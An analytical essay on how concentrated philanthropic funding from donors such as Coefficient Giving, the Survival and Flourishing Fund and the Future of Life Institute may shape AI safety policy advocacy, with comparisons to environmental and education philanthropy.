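# How philanthropic funding shapes the credibility and content of AI safety policy advocacy

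## Who pays for AI safety policy advocacy, and how money can change what is said

AI safety policy advocacy is organised work to win laws, rules or government practices that reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Nonprofit groups do most of this work, and a few rich donors supply much of their money. These donors could shape what the groups ask for, and lawmakers or voters who learn who paid may trust the advice less, whether or not the money changed it.

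### The work and its legal forms

Much of the work is research. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studies AI standards, controls on computing power and international agreements. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces the record of the institute's largest known grant, $11.5 million over two years.

Other groups campaign in public. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit founded in 2014, gathered over 50,000 signatures for an open letter against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In 2026 the institute also held what it called a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

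Donors also pay to train people for government. The grant list in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in EU technology policy. Alexander Berger, who heads the largest funder in the field, has said that the experts philanthropy supports "could then get hired by the regulators down the line" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

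US law sorts these activities by legal form, and the form decides how openly a group may push for a bill.

- A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from tax, but it may lobby only within limits and may not take part in elections. Under the test that many charities choose, the lobbying allowance starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of spending and stops at $1 million a year, however large the charity. Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying, which is why a think tank can publish on a bill all year and remain a charity.
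- A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare group. It may lobby without limit and do some election work, so long as elections are not its main purpose. Donors get no deduction, and the group need not name them publicly.
- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors, though a donor may be a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own backers private.

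A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. It may give general support, meaning money with no stated purpose attached, to a charity that lobbies. Many groups keep two bodies so that they can use both kinds of money. In its 2025 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put $289,000 towards the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 towards the separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund, its lobbying arm. Super PACs now work both sides of AI policy, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report. (Their publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is itself one of that fund's grantees.)

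### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It mainly directs money for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. AI is one of its dozen causes; it also funds malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform. According to Smith's article, it has given away $7 billion and expects to give $2 billion in 2026. It has also started seeking other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

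Many of the field's donors and staff entered it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or effort. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement's roots to utilitarian philosophy and to an online "rationalist" community that had worried about superintelligent machines since the 2000s. (Siméon Campos runs SaferAI, a group that also receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.) Effective altruists favour large, neglected problems, and they ask what a grant changes compared with what would have happened anyway. This reasoning led some of them to fund malaria nets and others to work on preventing human extinction. The movement's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when FTX collapsed.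 FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors. Berger told Smith that the label now carries "a lot of baggage", but he defended the aim behind it and noted that many of Coefficient Giving's staff come from outside the movement.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025, twelve evaluators scored the applications by estimating how much good each additional dollar would do at each group. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the results at the end. The round recommended $34.33 million in grants, including large ones to policy groups. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, was recommended $1.6 million, a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation $1 million, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think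 tank, $777,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $572,000, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving pays it in a year.

The Future of Life Institute is funded by a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The institute sold the tokens for around $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. Buterin had expected the sale to raise $10 million to $25 million. The institute's *Finances* page lists $85,000 of new income and $17 million of spending in 2024, with the endowment covering the difference.

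Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs some funds of its own. In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Only part of that agenda concerns severe risk. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has also begun to fund AI safety. Several other donors hold shares in AI companies, though the OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case. Austin Chen, who founded the small funder Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to such companies.

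### How much money there is

The most useful single list is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers all of AI safety, including technical research, and its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | In line with its own forecast |
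| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of an announced range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | The compiler's estimate |
| Six smaller funders | $29m | about $60m | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $554m | about $1.8bn | |

A fair estimate is a little over half a billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps three times that in 2026, but the second digit of either figure is unreliable. For Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending, the bulletin has $400 million, which its compiler reached by adding up public grants from two of the organization's funds. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million, which covers its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". The Survival and Flourishing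 Fund's row is too high as a measure of AI giving, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of the $34 million went to AI. Tallinn may never pay some of even that, because $9.7 million of the round consists of pledges to match other people's donations, which lapse if those donations do not come.

None of these totals shows policy advocacy separately. In 2025, $157 million of Coefficient Giving's money went to technical safety research, so advocacy received at most part of the rest.

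Counts that cover many years differ far more, depending on whether they measure spending or the value of gifts. The Buterin gift added $17 million to the field in 2024 if measured by what the Future of Life Institute spent, but its value exceeds everything in the 2025 column except perhaps Coefficient Giving. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications scholar and persistent critic of the AI safety movement, has published both kinds of count. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that earlier summaries of $500 million and $883 million had left out $665 million at the institute, and that the totals should be closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported a rounded figure of more than $1 billion after David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had repeated it.

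Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 totals $2.879 billion by adding past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments. About 71% of that, or $2.04 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving. Campos and Schiff put Coefficient Giving's AI grants at $330 million by 2023, and its own figures add $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. That makes about $850 million by the end of 2025, though some 2023 grants may be missing. More than half of the $2.04 billion must therefore come from 2026, from promises, or from grants that Coefficient Giving files under another heading. The map is a reasonable picture of the money that donors have given or plan to give, but it overstates what advocates had received and spent by the time it appeared.

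The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a much higher count, with $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged by a network around Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the press coverage of those numbers deceptive. The $5.9 billion figure is hard to reconcile with AI grants alone, because Coefficient Giving's lifetime total of $7 billion also includes its grants for vaccines and hen welfare.

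### How concentrated the funding is

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's share and adding the squares. Applied to funding, this sum is close to 0 when there are many small donors and equals 1 when there is only one. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration.

Coefficient Giving provides 71% of the funding on Weiss-Blatt's map. Squaring each donor's share and adding the results gives a concentration index of about 0.50 if the other 29% comes from many small donors, and 0.59 if it all comes from one. Funding is therefore about as concentrated as if two equal donors provided all of it. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when this index is above 0.18.

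The calculation assumes that all the dollars are comparable, but the map mixes different kinds. Two invented examples show that this can move the index a long way in either direction. If $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's figure were money it had yet to grant, while everyone else's figure was money already paid, removing that billion would lower its share to 56% and its contribution to the index from 0.50 to 0.31. If instead $300 million of the other donors' money were really Coefficient Giving's, counted again when a grantee passed it on, removing the duplicate would raise its share to 79% and its contribution to 0.63.

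Using figures from a single year reduces this problem. The funder bulletin's 2025 figures give a concentration index of 0.54, or 0.51 using Coefficient Giving's own lower total. The expected figures for 2026 give about 0.37, which is equivalent to fewer than three donors giving equal amounts. The index falls mostly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing so fast, but the 2026 figures are a forecast, based partly on doubling a half-year figure and partly on a job advertisement.

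The index also depends on whether the shares squared are those of donors or grantmakers. Across all its causes, Coefficient Giving got a fifth of its money from outside Good Ventures in 2025. If the same was true of its AI money, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 58% of the bulletin's total, and the index by donor would be nearer 0.36. For a think tank hoping to renew a grant, however, the source of the money probably matters less than the staff who recommend the renewal, who work for Coefficient Giving in either case. The higher figure, by grantmaker, is the better guide to how much one organisation's opinion counts.

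### Selection and influence

When funding is concentrated, a donor can sway a debate through selection or influence, which people who argue about AI safety money often confuse. Selection means that a funder chooses groups that already hold the views it favours. Influence means that a group changes what it says because of its funding, including by keeping quiet about some things in the hope of a grant.

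Suppose ten policy groups each have a budget of $1 million, and there is a proposal to require AI companies to get a licence before training their largest models. A donor who likes licensing gives $2 million each to four of the groups. A journalist later finds that all four funded groups support licensing, but only one of the other six does. Two quite different histories could explain this finding, even though it looks like the donor bought the groups' support.

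| | Selection only | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups for licensing before the grants | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Groups that changed position | 0 | 2 |
| Funded groups for licensing afterwards | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other groups for licensing afterwards | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Share of all budgets behind licensing | 50%, then 72% | 30%, then 72% |

The journalist sees the same thing in both histories. In the left-hand history, the donor found four groups that already agreed with it and helped them grow, so nobody changed their mind. In the right-hand history, two groups changed their views to match the donor's once money was on offer.

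The bottom row shows that selection can still distort the debate. Every advocate on the left is sincere, yet a legislator hears licensing backed by 72% of the money instead of half. Influence matters most for judging whether to believe a particular group, but selection also matters for judging whether the debate as a whole reflects what experts think.

Funders are fairly open about what they select for. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses "speculators", who weigh how well a request fits Tallinn's priorities, and applications normally have to get past them. Those priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals tells applicants that familiarity with its outlook will probably improve their odds, though it expects many strong applicants to disagree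 with its staff. These statements are good evidence that funders select whom they support, but they don't rule out funders also influencing what applicants say, because an applicant can read them and adjust a proposal to match.

Better evidence would compare what groups said before and after a grant, and set any change against that in similar unfunded groups, since events can shift everyone's views. If half the funded groups become more favourable to licensing in the year after an alarming accident, and a third of similar unfunded groups do the same, the grants can explain only the gap of about 17 percentage points. The comparison also has to start early enough, because a group that softened its position a year before applying, with the application in mind, could otherwise look as if it had always agreed with the funder. Coefficient Giving treats it as part of its job to help create organisations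 that it thinks should exist. Those organisations have no record from before the funding, so researchers would have to check what their founders had written earlier.

Rejected applicants, especially those that narrowly missed funding, are a natural control group for testing whether grants change what advocates say. Funders seldom publish lists of them. The closest substitute is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn chose to fund. But if funded and rejected groups both held back their views in the hope of a grant, they will look alike, and the comparison will miss the funder's influence. A researcher would also want to include groups that never applied.

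Sudden losses of funding are better evidence of whether money changes what grantees say, provided that the loss has nothing to do with what they said. The field has had one such loss, when FTX failed in November 2022. The advisers to its charitable fund resigned and said that they did not expect it to honour most of its grants (Fortune, 2022). Any group that had been holding back to please Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, could now speak freely. But the effect of losing the money is hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month and changed what almost everyone in the field was saying. Many of the groups that lost funding also had an obvious next funder to please, with much the same outlook.

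Buterin's gift, by contrast, was the largest in the field's history, and the Future of Life Institute says it was unconditional. The institute also says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who sits on its board. Buterin now complains that the institute has moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political campaigning on AI. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that he also warned about centralised AI safety policies and large-scale lobbying. His gift did not lead the institute to adopt his views, and it paid for years of campaigning that he has come to oppose.

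## How environmental funders choose which groups grow

Environmental groups in the United States took foundation money long before AI safety groups existed, and researchers have traced the grants back to 1961. Most of this research is about which groups foundations choose to fund, because American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, while what they tell grantees usually stays private.

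### How foundations built forest certification

A foundation that shapes a movement by choosing which groups to fund starts by defining the problem. If loggers are clearing a rainforest, it might blame weak laws, greedy companies, or shoppers' inability to tell responsibly logged timber from the rest. That diagnosis determines which groups look useful. The foundation then funds the groups that fit its plan, pays people to start new ones where none exist to carry out part of it, and leaves the rest with whatever funding they already had.

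The gap widens over time, because grants pay for the staff who write next year's applications. If two groups each start with a budget of $1 million a year, and grants let one grow by 20% annually while the other stays the same size, the growing group will have 86% of their combined budget after ten years, even if neither changes its platform.

The sociologist Tim Bartley studied forest certification in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), using grant data, interviews and archives. Some environmentalists wanted timber boycotts. Certification was a milder remedy, in which inspectors check forests against a standard and a label lets buyers choose wood from those that pass. The idea did not come from foundations alone. According to Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*, a case study based on the funders' own recollections, a nonprofit called Smartwood was already certifying timber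 in Indonesia.

But foundations supplied much of the structure. The grant record in MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international body to monitor certification. The council began in 1993. That year Fran Korten, a Ford Foundation grantmaker who had seen certification at work in Indonesia, returned to the United States and began looking for other funders. The group grew to 35 or 40 organisations, including grantees and timber companies, and met twice a year. After each meeting, the grantmakers met privately to go through ten to twenty pressing needs and discuss what each funder might pay for.

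Together they set up a US chapter of the council and a group to recruit corporate buyers, and they helped find people to run both. The MacArthur Foundation's *Certified Forest Products Council* lists $180,000 for the buyers' group in 1997 and $555,000 for its general operations in 1999. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund told Candid that foundations had catalysed or funded "ten, maybe fifteen institutions". A logging company or legislator who met all of these institutions might easily have taken their agreement for a broad, independent consensus.

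Northrop's foundation also paid to educate grassroots forest campaigners who had no place in the plan and "might otherwise have been hostile", according to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry*. This funding went beyond selecting groups because it was meant to change minds, but the fund gives no evidence that any campaigner was persuaded.

Soskis (2013), in *GiveWell Annotated Bibliography*, quotes Bartley's conclusion that the foundations' joint effort embedded activists in "new networks, logics, and standards of success". (GiveWell is the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.) In other words, campaigners could keep all their beliefs but start measuring progress in certified acres. By that measure the project did very well, as the certified area in the United States grew from nothing to more than 50 million acres in seven years. But Soskis points out that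 Bartley does not settle whether certification achieved more than boycotts would have.

Protest may also deserve some of the credit. In 1999 Home Depot, then the largest retailer of wood in the world, agreed to stop selling timber from endangered forests, after what the Rainforest Action Network describes as its two-year campaign. A retailer under that kind of pressure has an obvious use for a label, so activists whom the funders hadn't planned for probably helped create demand for the label the funders backed.

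### The plan behind the 2010 climate bill

Climate funders pooled their money earlier and on a larger scale. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation launched the Energy Foundation in 1991 to divide their large grants among smaller groups. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) explains that this saved grantees from pitching to many funders. It also let the Energy Foundation's staff alone decide what counted as a good climate project. The staff favoured renewable energy and efficiency, and promoted them with scientific evidence and appeals to economic benefit.

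In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several others hired consultants to work out what philanthropy should do about global warming. Their report, *Design to Win* (2007), set priorities for the next decade, including a cap on carbon emissions in the United States and Europe. It also called for far more money, though accounts of the sum differ. Nisbet says it called for an increase from $210 million a year to more than $600 million, while Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, says it called for $600 million on top of about $200 million. The sponsors then created ClimateWorks, another regranting body, and committed more than $1 billion to it over five years.

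Their main hope in the United States was a cap-and-trade law, under which the government sets a limit on total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lowers the limit over time. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare permits to those that can't. The House of Representatives passed such a bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, who had nowhere near the 60 votes he needed, gave up on passing one.

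Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, partly blames the failure on the funders' choice of which groups to build up. They had backed professional organisations such as the Environmental Defense Fund, which negotiated a bill with large companies through an alliance called the US Climate Action Partnership. A company could bargain for favourable terms inside the alliance while its trade association lobbied against the whole bill. The environmental groups had no alternative to the alliance, so they kept conceding.

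To reach the public, funders and donors mostly bought advertising. One campaign spent about $50 million during the Senate debate on ads about jobs and pollution that avoided the details of the bill. Just before the House vote, only 24% of poll respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Skocpol compares this with the health reform that Congress passed in March 2010. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with no history in health policy, had weighed two proposals in 2008. The consumer group Families USA offered to spread information in fifteen battleground states. Health Care for America Now, a new coalition, proposed a network of unions and community groups across all fifty states, all signed up to shared demands. Atlantic chose the coalition and supplied $27 million of the coalition's $47 million. After the Democrats lost a Senate seat in a January 2010 special election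 and the reform nearly failed, local groups in the network pressed wavering members of Congress to pass it. The climate bill had no comparable network behind it when it stalled a few months later, despite far larger spending.

Atlantic also shaped its movement by choosing which groups to fund, and it chose one that was noisier and further to the left. Funders choose the groups they think will work, which are not always the moderate ones, and climate funders had misjudged what would work.

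It is harder to show that their mistake killed the bill. Skocpol compares two cases that differ in more than their funding. Health reform was an old Democratic priority that the party could complete through a procedure needing only a simple majority in the Senate. Cap and trade needed 60 votes and split coal- and oil-state Democrats from the rest of their party. Republican votes had also moved out of reach. The gap between the parties in Congress on the League of Conservation Voters' 0-to-100 scale of environmental voting grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. A fifty-state climate network would have had to overcome all of these obstacles. Senate insiders whom Skocpol interviewed even dismissed the health coalition's contribution to passing health reform.

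Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* adds that many people outside environmental groups also failed to foresee the Tea Party, the conservative revolt that hardened Republican opposition. Bill McKibben, who helped found the activist group 350.org, objected in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a bill could pass and still do too little for the climate if its carbon price was weak. Skocpol argues convincingly that funders' choice of groups left the climate campaign lopsided, but much less convincingly that a balanced campaign would have won.

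### Where $557 million went afterwards

To examine what climate funders did next, Nisbet, a communication scholar at Northeastern University, compiled records of 2,502 grants that 19 foundations made for work in the United States between 2011 and 2015, and sorted them by main focus.

| Main focus of the grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy and efficiency policy | $140.3m | 25.2% |
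| Climate communication, media and mobilisation | $92.4m | 16.6% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | $91.4m | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6m | 13.0% |
| Limits on fossil fuels | $69.4m | 12.5% |
| Communication about renewable energy | $46.6m | 8.4% |
| Public transport and clean vehicles | $21.0m | 3.8% |
| Communication against fracking and the fossil fuel industry | $12.5m | 2.2% |
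| Other low-carbon energy | $10.5m | 1.9% |

A third of the money went to policy work and communication on renewables and efficiency. Of the $10.5 million for other low-carbon energy, about $8.4 million went towards making natural gas cleaner and safer, and $1.3 million towards capturing carbon from power plants. No grant promoted nuclear power, though one foundation gave $175,000 to oppose it. None of the grants concerned geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight).

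Funders learned from 2010. Over five years, carbon taxes and emissions trading, which had been central to their earlier plan, received about $740,000, roughly 0.1 percent of the total, while opposition to coal received $42 million. The Sierra Club, a membership organisation that had kept some distance from the cap-and-trade negotiations, became the largest recipient, with $48.9 million.

Funders also responded to the call for popular mobilisation, but mostly by paying large organisations to do it. Two foundations gave about $18 million of the $23.3 million for climate mobilisation to the Nature Conservancy and a joint project of the big environmental groups. Campaigns to make universities sell their fossil fuel shares and to stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline received about $1.4 million between them, though funders may have given more under other headings. Those campaigns still brought tens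 of thousands of people to rallies. A group with little funding can attract public attention if it has volunteers, which think tanks generally don't.

Nisbet has a stake in this argument. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities* places him close to ecomodernism, which favours nuclear power and natural gas. The Nathan Cummings Foundation helped pay for his 2018 study, as it had for his 2011 report on climate advocacy, which critics said exaggerated how well funded environmentalists were. He says his sponsors did not influence the 2018 study. In it, he wrongly writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but his own figures give them $230.4 million, or 41%.

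The absence of nuclear grants is striking but easy to overinterpret. Nisbet gave each grant a single label, so a grant to a group with many projects was counted only under its main one. The Bipartisan Policy Center, for example, received $10.3 million, and Nisbet names it among the think tanks that argued for investment beyond renewables. He also picked eight of the 19 foundations in the sample for their unusual focus or influence, and several have years of data missing. Finally, a list of grants doesn't show whether foundations turned nuclear advocates away or few applied.

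By the sum-of-squared-shares measure of concentration, the 19 climate funders score about 0.09, equivalent to eleven equal donors, while AI safety funding scored about 0.5 in 2025, equivalent to two. But eight of the climate funders belonged to the *Design to Win* alliance and gave 61% of the total. Counting the alliance as one donor raises the climate score to 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equal donors. Its members never coordinated closely enough to count as one donor. The Kresge Foundation, for example, spent heavily on adapting cities to a warmer climate, which the original plan had neglected. Still, a field with many donors can become almost as concentrated as AI safety if those donors follow the same plan.

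Newer grants suggest that the pattern can change, though slowly. Since 2016 Hewlett has given $850,000 to a project on energy policies with centre-right appeal, including advanced nuclear power. Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (2022) found that most of the money still went to intermediaries and large, long-established organisations, though environmental justice groups were receiving growing amounts.

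### Do donors tame movements?

Scholars have debated for decades whether this preference for professional organisations makes movements timid. The sociologists Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins argued in a 2005 book chapter that foundation money went mainly to established, professionally run environmental groups and pulled the movement towards polite reform. Truthout's *Why the Environmental Movement Is Not Winning* similarly reports the much-cited statistic that groups with budgets above $5 million are 2% of all environmental groups but receive more than half of the grants and donations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a group has a large budget mainly because people gave it money.

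A better test must include groups that received no grants. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) matched grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental groups operating at the time. Nisbet cites it as support for the view that foundations favour large groups skilled in policy analysis, lobbying and lawsuits.

The best reply to critics is *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, a California study in which Francisco Delfin and Shui-Yan Tang tested the claim that foundations serve as tools of elite control. They found grants to local activists as well as national centrist groups, and called the pattern "much more complicated" than critics had suggested. These grants don't rule out concentrated funding, since a foundation can fund dozens of grassroots groups and still put most of its money into a few large ones. Even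 so, a small grant may matter a great deal to a group with two staff.

The dispute goes back to research on the civil rights movement. *Channeling Black Insurgency*, by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986), compared the timing of Black protest with the timing of foundation grants. Most of the money came after the protests and in response to them, which suggested that donors had not started the movement. The grants favoured professional organisations with lawyers and paid staff over the groups that had led the marches. Jenkins and Eckert used the term "channelling" to describe how this funding helped steer the movement towards office work and litigation.

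Defenders of the donors can accept all of this and still point out that protest was already declining when the largest sums arrived, so the grants can't be the main reason for the decline. They can add that a movement that has just won new laws needs lawyers to enforce them. But the timing alone can't rule out that activists saw where the money was going and became more professional to get some. Stephen Heintz, who heads the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, believes protest movements deserve support because social change almost always comes from below, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*. He has an obvious interest in the question, but the civil rights data support him on whether activists or funders moved first.

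Political scientist Megan Ming Francis offers the most direct evidence that a donor changed a group's course. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), she studies the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which became known in the 1910s and 1920s for fighting lynching and mob violence. In the 1920s the NAACP sought money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. Using archival records, Francis argues that the fund's white directors pressed their own priorities on an organisation short of cash, and that education replaced racial violence as its main focus. The legal campaign that followed eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis uses the term "movement capture" to describe how a funder uses a group's financial weakness to redirect its work.

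This is influence in the strict sense, since the same organisation changed its priorities while a funder was pressing it to. Critics question who influenced whom. In a 2021 exchange with Francis called *Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?*, the legal historian John Fabian Witt argued that Black leaders used the fund for their own purposes. James Weldon Johnson ran the NAACP and also sat on the fund's board. Lynchings had become less common during the 1920s, which gave the organisation its own reason to take up new causes, and it still sought a federal law against lynching in the 1930s. Francis makes a good case that the money affected the balance of the NAACP's work, but we don't know how far its leaders would have moved towards education anyway. The later victory in *Brown* does not settle the question, because nobody knows what a better-funded campaign against racial violence would have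 won.

Researchers who study environmental funders have no records as intimate as those archives. In 2002 the journalist Mark Dowie alleged that the Energy Foundation kept critical grantees in line by warning them that they might lose their funding, which Nisbet reports only as an allegation. Korten, from the funders' side, told Candid that there is a fine line between "suggesting" and "dictating". If such pressure worked, a list of grants would not show it, because a grantee that gave in would keep its funding.

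The order of events can sometimes help show whether funders chose a group for its existing position or changed that position. Skocpol dates the Sierra Club's harder line against industry to a change of director in March 2010. Nisbet's data begin in 2011 and include about $35 million from the Bloomberg and MacArthur foundations for the club's campaign against coal. These donors apparently found a group that already wanted to fight coal and made the group much bigger, which is selection. But the club may have guessed in 2010 that donors would pay for a campaign against coal, and the grants may have kept it on coal for longer than its members would have chosen. Settling this would take a study like Justin Farrell's, which examined the texts and funding of organisations that cast doubt on climate change, but rejected applicants are as hard to trace in climate policy as in AI.

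## How education funders pay for research, advocacy and reform together

A foundation that wants to change American school policy can fund the studies that diagnose a problem, the groups that cite those studies to lawmakers, the experts who later advise officials, and the schools that try the remedy. A legislator may then hear the same proposal from a professor, a business lobby and a teachers' union, and conclude that three independent parties agree.

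The strength of that agreement as evidence depends on how it came about. Suppose a legislator gives a policy an even chance of working and consults three experts, each of whom judges such policies correctly 70% of the time. If they work independently and all favour the policy, the chance that it works rises to 93%. If all three rely on a single study that has a 70% chance of being right, the chance is only 70%. The evidence can be weaker still if a funder selects the experts. In a pool of thirty such experts, about nine would favour the policy even if it didn't work. A funder could therefore almost always find three sincere supporters, and hearing from them should barely change the legislator's initial estimate of 50%.

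Education is a good field for studying this problem, because researchers there have compared grants with testimony to Congress and interviewed foundation staff.

### Many foundations, the same grantees

Education donors had a reason to join forces, since critics used to call them ineffective (Reckhow, 2012, *Let's All Grant Together*). Much of the criticism concerned the Annenberg Challenge, which spread $500 million across 18 sites to support locally developed reforms.

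Sarah Reckhow, a political scientist at Michigan State University, then studied what the 15 largest education foundations did with their money in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Reckhow and Snyder (2014), in *The expanding role of philanthropy in education politics*, found growing support for national advocacy groups and for organisations that compete with public school systems. They also found that foundations increasingly funded the same grantees. Sparks (2013), in *Ed. Funders Giving More to Same Few, Studies Show*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, and the last column below follows from them. (Six of the 15 foundations also support coverage in Education Week, which published the article.)

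| Year | To groups that several of the foundations funded | Share of their giving | To all other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about $90m | under 25% | over $270m |
| 2005 | $230m | 35% | about $430m |
| 2010 | $540m | 64% | about $300m |

Between 2005 and 2010, the foundations' total giving rose by less than a third, while the money they gave to shared grantees more than doubled. Some overlap would arise by chance as foundations gave more, but probably not this much. Groups outside the shared set competed for less money as a result.

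This doesn't prove that the foundations coordinated, since several donors may separately admire the same group. Not all of the shared money paid for advocacy, either. Three of the five best-funded groups in 2010 were linked with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and a fourth was Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in poor areas.

### Witnesses who share a funder

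In a 2015 paper, *Singing from the Same Hymnbook*, Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, studied links between two of the foundations and congressional testimony on teacher quality. The foundations were those of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and his then wife, Melinda, and of the businessman Eli Broad. The researchers compared tax records with the testimony and, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reforming the Education Debate*, looked for reports that two or more witnesses cited.

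Anthony Cody, a former teacher and persistent critic of the Gates Foundation, published long extracts from the paper. Between 2005 and 2010 the two foundations cut their grants to local nonprofits by 59% and raised those for national advocacy by 140%, to nearly $60 million. The share of the witnesses who came from organisations with Gates money rose from about 15% in 2003 to nearly 60% in 2011. Many of them cited the same few reports in favour of judging teachers by test scores, while sceptics had no comparable network. One Gates Foundation informant said that such reports go through plenty of research and vetting, but "you pretty much know what the report is going to say".

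The rise from 15% to 60% shows that lawmakers heard from Gates grantees more often, but it is a poor measure of influence. A foundation that funds more groups will have more grantees among the witnesses even if committees choose witnesses as before. Cody writes that these witnesses were "on the Gates payroll", but a grant to a large think tank may have nothing to do with the person who testifies.

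*How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021) found that witnesses from grant-funded groups were more likely to support the new teacher evaluations. Witnesses who mentioned specific research were no more or less likely to support them. Shared funding therefore predicted agreement better than the use of research did, which counts against the view that funders' studies won the argument. Funders may have influenced what the groups said, or they may have chosen groups that already agreed. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse* records that this research also had philanthropic funding.

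Tompkins-Stange's book *Policy Patrons* (2016) describes how foundation staff saw their work. It draws on about 60 confidential interviews, mostly about four foundations, and on the 18 months she spent working at a large, unnamed foundation. In a Ford School talk about the book, she divides the foundations by who sets the goals. The Gates and Broad foundations usually chose a policy and then looked for groups to carry it out. "We treat our grantees as contractors," one person told her. The Kellogg and Ford foundations more often let local groups choose their own aims, though Ford also worked closely with officials.

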